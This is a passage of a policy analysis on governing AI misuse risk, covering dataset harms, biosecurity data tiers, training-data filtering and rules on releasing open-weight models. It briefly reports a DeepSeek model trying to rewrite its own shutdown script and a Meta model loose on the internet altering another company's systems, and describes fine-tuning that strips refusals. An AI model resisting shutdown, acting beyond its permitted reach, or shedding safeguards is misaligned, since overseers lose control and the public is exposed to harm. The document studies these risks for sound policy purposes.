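The hardest part of this system to copy is its enforcement, which relies on the threat of losing federal grants. A five-year ban would be a serious penalty for any medical school but would matter little to a company that has never had a grant. The government could reach academic design tools without a new statute by narrowing the computational exemption, and it could make review a condition of using publicly funded computers. Leading AI companies rely mostly on private money, so a review requirement for them would have to come from a law or from the firms that rent them computers and host their files.

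In biology, regulators could also screen orders for synthetic DNA, which somebody who wants to build a designed virus usually has to buy. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* describes a White House framework for screening these purchases, which the 2025 executive order told officials to revise or replace. In June 2026, according to Nextgov, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei joined other executives and scientists in asking lawmakers to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. Such a rule would apply to private buyers as well as grant holders, and to designs from any model, including those already published. It would not stop the misuse of tools that find software flaws, because an attacker can use the results without ordering anything.

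## Datasets: how far ahead harm can be foreseen

A dataset is one step further from harm than the biological models that American research policy exempts. Usually nobody is hurt until someone trains a model on the data and someone else uses the model. By then the dataset's maker may have lost track of the data, so any precaution has to come early, when the harm is hardest to predict.

### How far each test reaches

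LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B, an index of almost six billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. Developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for copyright infringement because it had downloaded one of his pictures to check that it matched its caption. According to Open Future's *LAION vs Kneschke* (2024), the Hamburg court distinguished between creating the dataset, training a model on it and using the trained model, and ruled only on the first. LAION won, both there and on appeal in December 2025. Freshfields' *AI Training & Copyright Part 2* (2026) reports that LAION could rely on an exception for scientific research even though companies might later use the dataset commercially. A further appeal is possible.

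Copyright law governs permission to copy, so the case does not settle who is responsible for harm. But it shows that a test based on the maker's own purpose does not cover what others do later. LAION's purpose was research, and how companies later used the index did not change that.

A foreseeable-use test covers harms further downstream, but estimates of those harms become less accurate at each step. To estimate how much misuse a face dataset will lead to, its makers have to guess how many groups will train a model on the photographs, how many people will use each model, and what share of those people will misuse it. If each guess could be three times too high or too low, the estimate could be 27 times too high or too low. The makers can still foresee the kind of misuse, but not the amount.

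Even the way a dataset is used can change over time. In 2007 researchers released Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of news photographs for testing face recognition. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) found that the best reported accuracy on one of the dataset's tests rose from 84.5 per cent in 2010 to 99.9 per cent about a decade later. As the technology improved, companies began to use the dataset to advertise their products. Only 3 of the 38 results added to the dataset's website before 2014 were commercial, compared with 41 of the 49 added after 2016. In 2019 the website added a warning not to judge commercial systems by the dataset, partly because it contained too few people from many groups. A court could hardly blame the makers for failing to foresee in 2007 a market that did not exist, though it might ask why the warning came only 12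 years after the release.

Other problems are there from the start. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures released in 2009, included racist and misogynistic slurs among its labels for people. Critics drew attention to this in 2019, but Peng and colleagues think people would have found the labels offensive in 2009 too, so reading the labels then would have been enough to discover the problem.

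An actual-use test has the opposite difficulty, because somebody has to trace a harm back through the model to the data. Peng and colleagues examined how researchers cite 38 datasets and found that none had a permanent identifier. In 42 of 446 citations, they could not work out which dataset the paper meant. Tracing the data behind a commercial face-recognition product would probably be harder, because companies do not routinely cite their datasets as researchers do.

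### Withdrawn face datasets

MS-Celeb-1M was a Microsoft collection of about ten million photographs of nearly 100,000 people, taken from the web without their permission. DukeMTMC was footage of people walking around Duke University, recorded for research on tracking a person from one camera to another. The makers withdrew both in 2019, after critics had investigated how they gathered the images and who was using them. Microsoft explained that "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the rules of the university's ethics board.

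Peng and colleagues then checked whether people had stopped using the data. They read about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or one of its derivatives. Among papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawals, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC. Scaled up to all the citing papers, that is roughly 270 and 370 uses, and the true figures are probably higher because nobody has a complete list of derivatives.

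Most of this use was through derivatives. Other researchers had cropped the pictures, corrected the labels or added new ones, and shared the results under new names. MS-Celeb-1M itself was still available from two file-sharing archives. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) adds that a group at Imperial College London offered a cleaned version as training data for a face-recognition competition at a leading conference in 2019. Many users may not have known anything was wrong, since neither maker had clearly told people to stop using the data.

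Licences did little to restrict later uses. Microsoft had allowed only non-commercial research, but Peng and colleagues found 21 public code repositories offering models trained on the photographs, of which only three passed on that restriction. The other eighteen used licences that permit commercial use. It was unclear whether Microsoft's terms covered trained models at all, and Microsoft added to the confusion by taking down the page with the licence when it withdrew the dataset. A company unwilling to risk training on the photographs could download a model that someone else had trained on them.

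A later count looks more encouraging, but it may be too low. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that were still using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022. Its first search found none, and it found these four only by searching Google instead. The count also leaves out products whose makers do not publish their code.

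Withdrawing a dataset still works poorly. In July 2026 Kaggle, a dataset-sharing website, removed a collection of images for copyright infringement. Researchers had used the images to train models to predict strokes. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports that journals have retracted several papers based on problematic Kaggle datasets, while other journals have published new papers that use them.

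Some critics of these datasets oppose withdrawing them. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit that found misogynistic and pornographic material in an earlier LAION collection, argues that closing a dataset after an audit does little to fix the underlying problems and keeps other researchers from studying the data. That is a good argument when the problem is biased labels, which people can study and correct. It is much weaker when people object to their pictures being included, and it fails for material that is illegal to possess.

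Peng and colleagues would make dataset creators responsible for maintaining their data throughout its life. Creators could approve risky requests one at a time, require permission for new kinds of derivative, and mark a withdrawn dataset as withdrawn wherever copies remain. Conferences could refuse papers that use withdrawn data. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that these measures depend on good faith. The measures would also mean more unpaid work for people who already get little credit for making datasets.

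### Abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023 researchers at Stanford found links to child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B. Fortune (2023) reported more than 3,200 suspected images, about a third of which outside experts had confirmed. LAION took the dataset down at once and urged everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it.

LAION had clearly foreseen the problem, since it had tried to filter out such material before publishing, but its filters were not good enough. Child-protection organisations keep lists of "hashes", digital fingerprints of known abuse images, which a dataset maker can compare with its own images without anyone having to look at them. According to LAION (2024), it did this after the scandal with more than 16 million hashes and removed 2,236 links. It now recommends the same check to anyone who builds a dataset from the web. A court applying the Hand formula would probably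 find that LAION should have run the check before publishing, because the harm was severe and the check was a small burden for an organisation that could get the lists.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and notes that many of the links were probably dead. But it is an upper bound only on links to images that the organisations already knew about, because a hash list cannot catch an abuse image that nobody has reported.

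In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion links. People with old copies can compare them with the new index and delete any links that are missing from it. LAION also removed tens of millions of harmless links, so the comparison doesn't reveal which ones lead to abuse images. The method depends on people choosing to use it. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes how hard it is to clean an open dataset or stop its spread when no central body hosts the images. Cleaning the index also doesn't change models already trained on the old one.

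Harm was easiest to foresee in this case because the illegal material was in the dataset itself, and the maker did not have to predict anyone else's behaviour. But researchers could find it only because LAION had published the index. Open Future argues that larger companies probably have similar private datasets that no outsider can check. A rule that punishes only what outsiders discover would give dataset makers a reason to keep their data private.

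### Restricting data by what a model could learn from it

Some biological data is harmless to read but might still teach a model something dangerous. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to the abilities it could be expected to give a model.

| Level | Data, in general terms | Proposed access |
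|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Data from which a model could learn what certain viruses generally look like | Managed access, with logs of use |
| 2 | Data on properties such as how viruses move between species | Users with accredited identities |
| 3 | Data on what makes viruses more dangerous to people | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than those in nature | Screening in advance |

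For the upper levels, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment", sending their code to a secure computer that holds the data. Staff would check the results before release. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records, though not for training very large models. For the most hazardous data, the weights of any model trained there would also have to stay on the secure computer.

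Under the proposal, reviewers have to predict only what a model could learn, not who will train or misuse it. Like the American research policies, the levels use the phrase "reasonably anticipated", which Bloomfield and colleagues themselves criticise as too vague for non-experts to apply. They propose an independent Pathogen Data Board to turn the levels into technical rules specifying the virus families, kinds of data and quantities each level covers. Scientists would have guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. The rules would bind privately funded researchers as well as grant holders, closing a gap in the present policy.

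The levels would cover only newly created data. This avoids a futile attempt to recall files that have been public for years, but the benefit would come slowly. The levels also rest on the assumption that a model can acquire a dangerous ability only if it is trained on data closely related to that ability. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong. Some models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well viruses will survive and reproduce, without the experimental measurements that the upper levels are meant to protect. If larger models can do this more generally, the levels will have to change.

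Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed governing a narrow band of biological data much like sensitive health records. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that Steph Guerra, who led a RAND report on AI and biological weapons, wants big public projects to produce medical data, with tiered access to the datasets most open to misuse. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposes managed access partly because American biological data is scattered among incompatible collections, and a common system could make it more useful to legitimate scientists.

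The strongest worry is that controlling access to data could slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points to 2020, when scientists began designing vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genome online. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That addresses the worry for data collected after officials recognise the outbreak, but it does less for scientists who would have wanted to study related viruses beforehand. Someone would also still have to decide quickly that an outbreak is significant.

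### Leaving hazardous data out of training

Model developers can also leave out hazardous data voluntarily. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the developers of two biological models excluded certain viral data, and that the models then did much worse on tasks involving those viruses. But when other researchers trained one of the models further on data of the missing kind, it recovered some of the ability. The missing data was still available elsewhere, so leaving it out did not stop anyone able to train the model from adding it back.

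Results for language models are more encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, removing hazardous biology from the training text for some models but not others. Their simplest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. A more careful version, used in the last stage, passed flagged documents to a small model that checked whether each was really a concern. In that stage, it removed about half as many documents as the simple filter did.

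Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. It took a day and a half on 80 advanced chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost under $10,000 at $3 per chip-hour. A dataset maker could do it once for everybody who trains on the data, and at that cost it is hard to justify refusing.

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, against 25 per cent for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder format in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that format, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

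The researchers mainly tested whether further training could restore the knowledge that filtering had removed. After 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of specialist text, the filtered models had still not learned most of it. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, usually failed within a few hundred steps. When the researchers trained models on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, as an innocent downstream developer might, one of the best of these earlier safeguards also failed, but the filtered models were unaffected.

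O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge limits to their findings. They think the real obstacle for an attacker is getting good data, because anyone able to run 100 steps of training can probably run many more. The test questions and the matching collection of 24,453 documents cost more than $200,000 to make. The difficulty of getting data may explain why filtering lasted better here than in the biological models, where the missing data already existed in a usable form, although the two sets of experiments measured different things. A filtered model could still use hazardous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool, and no defence in the study withstood further training combined with supplied text. Filtering does not seem to work for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which do not depend on a few precise facts. The models were also small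 and less capable than others of their size.

In a 2026 follow-up, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered out medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual words instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the models' knowledge of related subjects. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. The largest filtered models had about as much medical knowledge as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Even these models were far smaller than commercial ones.

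### Limiting who may receive data

The United States has also restricted data according to who receives it. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), which took effect on 8 April 2025, restricts giving large amounts of Americans' sensitive data to six "countries of concern" or to "covered persons" connected with them, including companies those countries own and people who live there. CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule* lists the six countries as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba.

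The rule's threshold is 100 people for human genomes, 1,000 for biometric identifiers such as face scans, 10,000 for health or financial records and 100,000 for ordinary identifiers linked together. The rule applies even if names are removed. It forbids selling the data to a covered person, but hiring a covered company to process it may be lawful if the American company meets security requirements. A contract to sell the data to any other foreign buyer must forbid resale to covered persons.

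Occidental College describes the rule as working like an export control, but it is simpler to apply than the end-use rules for chips because the government has already decided that the recipient is the risk. A hospital that sells 150 Americans' genomes to a Shanghai laboratory breaks the rule whether the laboratory wants to cure cancer or build a surveillance system. The rule is also stricter about what a seller ought to find out, since it covers what the seller "reasonably should have known", much like the negligence standard that BIS proposed for exporters in 2004 and later withdrew. According to the *Data Security Program Cheat Sheet*, civil penalties can reach $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a wilful violation can bring 20 years in prison.

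The rule can also apply to a model trained on a dataset. One of its examples is a chatbot trained on Americans' health records that can be prompted to reveal them. If the company knows or should know this, selling a covered person access to the chatbot counts as selling the data. This does not apply to a model that has learned from the records but cannot reproduce them, because the rule restricts access to personal data, not to the abilities a model gains from it. A Chinese company could use such a model to recognise faces or predict diseases without receiving anybody's record.

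The rule also excludes data that is already lawfully available to the public through open repositories. Like the exclusion for published information in export law, it therefore places a heavier burden on a university that vets applicants for its data than on one that posts the data for everyone, although privacy law may prevent the posting. Research under a federal grant is exempt, but the University of Pennsylvania's *DOJ Regulations Regarding Bulk U.S. Sensitive Data* states that the university's researchers are responsible for checking whether their transactions comply.

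### Disclosing what went into a model

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the European market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. Providers of models already on the market have until August 2027. The requirement also covers free and open-source models, which are exempt from some of the Act's other documentation rules.

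Under the European Commission's template, developers have to name the large public datasets they used and the websites that supplied the most scraped material, generally the top 10 per cent of domains by volume. Smaller companies may list fewer domains. Developers also have to say whether they trained on their users' data or on text and images generated by other models, and how they dealt with copyright objections and illegal content. They do not have to list individual works.

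A summary helps with the tracing that an actual-use test depends on, though it does not make any use unlawful. If the duty had existed when developers were training on LAION-5B, anyone could have listed the affected general-purpose models on the day Stanford published its findings. Regulators could then have asked each developer what it had done about the images. Photographers like Kneschke could also find out which companies had trained on a collection containing their work, and sue one of them instead of the non-profit that made the index.

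The disclosure requirement would still miss several of the earlier cases. A company that sells only face recognition does not supply a general-purpose model, so it would not have to name MS-Celeb-1M. A developer who names a derivative dataset may not know what its makers built it from. Developers can describe commercially licensed collections in general terms. This protects trade secrets, but it gives the public the least information about datasets that outsiders cannot inspect.

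## Open-weight models: testing for misuse before release

Developers test a finished general model to find out what people can do with it, because a summary of what went into its training is a poor guide to that. They measure how much the model would help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and compare that with the help the same person could get elsewhere. Developers of open-weight models have to do this before release.

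### What a release adds

Marginal risk, the harm that a release adds, became a common standard for judging open weights in 2024. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, published that February by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, set out a way to assess it. Under its framework, anyone who claimed that open models worsened some misuse had to describe the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then show how much risk open models added and how hard it would be to defend against. The paper found that research at the time was mostly too thin to answer these questions. In July the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that advised monitoring open weights, compared them with closed models and older technology such as search engines. It concluded that the evidence was not enough to justify restrictions or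 to rule them out permanently.

Since then the alternatives have improved. In 2024 an attacker without access to a particular open model might have used a search engine instead, but today he would probably use another open model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months in July 2026. These figures measure different things, so the gap may have narrowed less than they suggest. On the institute's estimate, abilities like those Anthropic announced for Mythos in April 2026 would have reached open models between August and November.

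The result of a misuse test depends heavily on what the model is compared with. For example, a new open model might be far better than a search engine at planning an attack, but no better than an open model published last month. An equally able closed model is a weaker argument for release than an equally able open one, because the closed model's provider can watch for misuse and close accounts.

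### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could train the model further until it reached "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

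*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tested an open-weight model by acting as attackers. They assumed a skilled group that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions, including some about finding errors in laboratory instructions. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

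OpenAI's researchers compared the modified model with open models from Chinese developers and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. On further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 model with a browser. It scored below o3 on hacking tests and completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the modified model did not reach High, and the company released the original.

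Earlier developers had usually counted how often the released version refused dangerous requests, which shows little about what a determined attacker could do with the weights. Tests run with the provider's filters on can also mislead, because anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12 per cent of runs with the provider's filters and 40 per cent without them.

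Some weaknesses in OpenAI's study overstate the risk that gpt-oss added, and others understate it. The researchers gave the rival models no malicious training, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and overestimated what gpt-oss added. But their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. They also did not try retraining the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, and attackers can apply methods invented after 2025 to the same weights. The hacking results are especially out of date. In 2025 the researchers could say that the best models were well below expert attackers, but by June 2026 Anthropic was restricting Mythos to a small group of partners.

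OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, yet the model did about as well on biology as a comparable OpenAI model trained without that reduction. *Deep Ignorance* reports much better results from removing nearly all the hazardous text, which suggests that removing only part of it is not enough.

Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging releases only by marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of models already available. Suppose a developer may publish any model that scores no more than five points above the best open model on a test of dangerous abilities. Ten releases, each scoring four points higher than the last, would raise the best open score by 40 points without breaking the rule. A fixed upper limit would prevent this, but it is hard to decide where to set one because nobody knows which score corresponds to a real attack.

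### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Scores on written tests do not show what a person could do in a laboratory. MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, asked an open Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus, and it answered. This shows that the safeguards had been removed, but not that the answer would have worked.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether LLMs help novices with laboratory work. In summer 2025 they recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone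 on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results.

Four people in the model group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The model group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, just short of statistical significance. Models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

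Because so few novices succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect even if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. The results are compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to a 2.6-fold increase, which would have meant about 17 successes per hundred novices instead of seven. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all the tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range again included no benefit.

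The trial measures how much models help people who already have the internet, but not how much more open weights help than closed models. It also left out getting materials and setting up a laboratory, which an attacker would have to do. The models were closed, but their safety classifiers were off, so they are a fair stand-in for open models of similar ability, and open models have probably reached that level since. Hong and colleagues say the results should not be treated as a worst-case estimate, since newer models make fewer mistakes and people are getting better at using them. The results also don't show how much models would help a trained virologist, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question.

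The two studies are therefore compatible. OpenAI tested how capable a well-funded expert could make its model, while Hong and colleagues tested how much beginners gained from models they were given. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs both results, because a model might be useless to amateurs but valuable to a small team of specialists.

### European duties for general-purpose models

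The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models on the European market, wherever the providers are based. A provider must prepare technical documentation for regulators, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model is normally "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video (Gomes 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*).

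Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, they must publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. A ban on commercial use disqualifies the model. Exempt providers based outside Europe also don't have to appoint an EU representative. All exempt providers still need a copyright policy and a training summary, but they can qualify without publishing their training data or code. The exemption makes sense for a small developer, although a company building on the model may need the missing documentation more than the weights.

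Providers lose the exemption if their model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. They must then notify the Commission, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. Open and closed developers have the same duties. The duty to prevent theft becomes pointless once a model's weights are public, but the testing duty is more valuable for open weights than for closed ones. According to Özcan and colleagues, the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act acknowledges that open developers can hardly monitor misuse. It encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

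The threshold will still miss some dangerous models. Gomes points out that capable models small enough for ordinary computers may fall below it, and OpenAI's researchers expected even small open models could eventually reach High capability. The university's voice-cloning model would probably fall outside the general-purpose rules because it does only one thing.

### State laws and the federal review

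California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Developers must publish a report on each new model before deploying it, and those above the law's revenue threshold must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Deployment includes giving others a model to copy or modify, so publishing weights counts, and there is no open-source exemption. The law relies on these disclosures, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and does not forbid the release of a dangerous model.

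SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Information in a model's answers does not count if it is already public in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook to show that the information was already available, but not a rival's open model. This is sensible because otherwise a series of small releases could keep lowering the standard.

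New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's SB 53 but gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. The legislature's original bill would have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version agreed with the governor dropped the ban. Lawfare reports that the White House wants Congress to stop states from penalising developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". This proposal would threaten state liability laws more than SB 53's disclosure duties, which concern the developer's own conduct.

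At the federal level, an executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary arrangement giving them up to 30 days' access to "covered frontier models" before the developer shares them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order rules out using the section on this arrangement to create a compulsory licence, and does not mention open weights.

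The agencies finished the framework in August, but the White House had not published it by mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Public accounts of its contents rely on unnamed sources. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed-source models and states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. POLITICO's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption, citing three people.

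That exemption is valuable because the review may be less voluntary than it looks. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that the export controls on Anthropic's models came ten days after the order. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. In July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider release.

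The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exemption because open and closed models have different life cycles and security properties, so it argues that the same checks would produce paperwork without equal protection. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the consultant Joseph Hoefer says the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. He has a point, since a voluntary review can't do much about a foreign laboratory that declines to take part.

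The argument is much less convincing for American developers. MacCarthy describes how a contractor's mistake during a security test let Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model from Meta, onto the internet, where it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. If the framework excludes that release, the government will not have reviewed the model or its safeguards before Meta publishes weights it cannot take back. Thirty days of testing would be more useful for that release than for a closed model, which its developer can repair after launch. The exemption also matches export law's exclusion for published material, so an American developer that publishes its weights avoids both forms of federal control.

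A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, that much of this use is hard to track, and that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave.

| Rule | Models covered | Required before release | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose | Normally above 10^23 operations | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary | Exempt from most documentation |
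| EU, systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 operations | The above, plus evaluation and risk reduction | No exemption |
| California | Above 10^26 operations | Public report, and a safety framework from large companies | No exemption |
| US federal review | Models with advanced hacking ability | Up to 30 days' government access, if the developer agrees | Reportedly excluded |

### The original developer or the modifier

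Most of these duties fall on the original developer, even though somebody else may make the model dangerous. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if its extra training uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the cutoff is 10^25. A company that cannot determine or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For ordinary models, the new provider's duties cover only its own changes. A company such as Cursor, which trained an open model much further, might exceed the cutoff, but most people who fine-tune a model will use far less computing power.

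Gomes objects that the modifications most important for safety need the least computing power. The AI Security Institute found that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that might take about 10^17 operations, a hundred million times fewer than the 10^25 in the example. The European rule therefore covers someone who makes a model much more capable, but not someone who makes it obey every request. Lowering the threshold would not solve this, since a hobbyist who trains a model on thousands of recipes uses more computing power than a criminal who removes its refusals.

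Williams, Schuett and Anderljung considered placing duties directly on downstream developers who modify models. They worried that these developers are too numerous and varied for regulators to supervise, and that the rules would discourage useful work. They expected that original developers would have to reduce the risks of later modification, and thought direct duties on modifiers might be justified where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They also suggested clarifying how existing liability law applies to modifiers and issuing voluntary guidance.

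An original developer can do more to prevent misuse if it keeps the weights. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a closed OpenAI model with ten examples, for less than 20 cents, through the company's own fine-tuning service. OpenAI could respond by checking the examples customers submit. A developer that publishes its weights never sees those examples, but before release it can make the foreseeable modifications itself and use the results to decide whether to publish, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A law could require such testing and specify the attacker's assumed budget, so that developers would know how much testing is enough.

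A duty on modifiers would work better if it depended on what they did to the safeguards. It could apply to people who knowingly remove protections against the worst misuse and then distribute the result. It should cover only knowing removal because, as Özcan and colleagues note, well-meaning users can weaken a model's safety training by accident, and standard tests often fail to reveal it. Such a rule would still do little about anonymous modifiers, which is a good reason to keep the main testing duty on the original developer.

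### Releasing models in tiers

Özcan and colleagues want developers to release a model openly only when there is credible evidence that its risks are manageable, with stricter conditions for more capable models. They point out that without common standards, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

DeepSeek adopted a version of this idea on 3 December 2026. According to ChinaTechNews, the company will compare each new model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones. It will make separate comparisons for hacking, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control, because a model with an average overall score may still lead in one dangerous area.

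| DeepSeek's tier | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis of critical limits, measures to reduce risk, possibly a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin below the critical limits |

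Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, adds that DeepSeek will test every model it plans to publish without the filters that run on its own servers. The policy turns the idea of marginal risk into a working release rule, and its limits on L3 models partly address the problem of small increases in risk adding up. The problem remains in the lowest tier, because a careless release by any rival raises the risk level below which DeepSeek applies only standard procedures.

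Nobody outside DeepSeek can check most of this. The committee has at least seven members from the company's management and departments, and it invites outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek will give its reasons for each release in the model's documentation but has not promised to publish its full safety analysis for L3 models. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests. A law could require an outside body to review L3 decisions, which should be few enough to make this practical.

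Gomes mainly argues that restricting open weights may make people less safe. Few countries have the chips to train advanced models, and he cites research that found public cloud computing centres in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered the processors AI needs. Open weights let people elsewhere run AI without depending on a foreign company. If governments restrict them, he expects people to turn to unofficial copies and to providers outside Western rules, where regulators can see even less.

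His evidence is mostly about other restrictions. He cites chip smuggling and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden AI tools. This evidence shows that people evade controls, but it doesn't show that holding back a few of the strongest models would push ordinary users into illicit use. A ministry that wants to summarise documents in its own language could do so with an L1 model. The objection is much stronger against a general ban, or against tiers that regulators keep widening.

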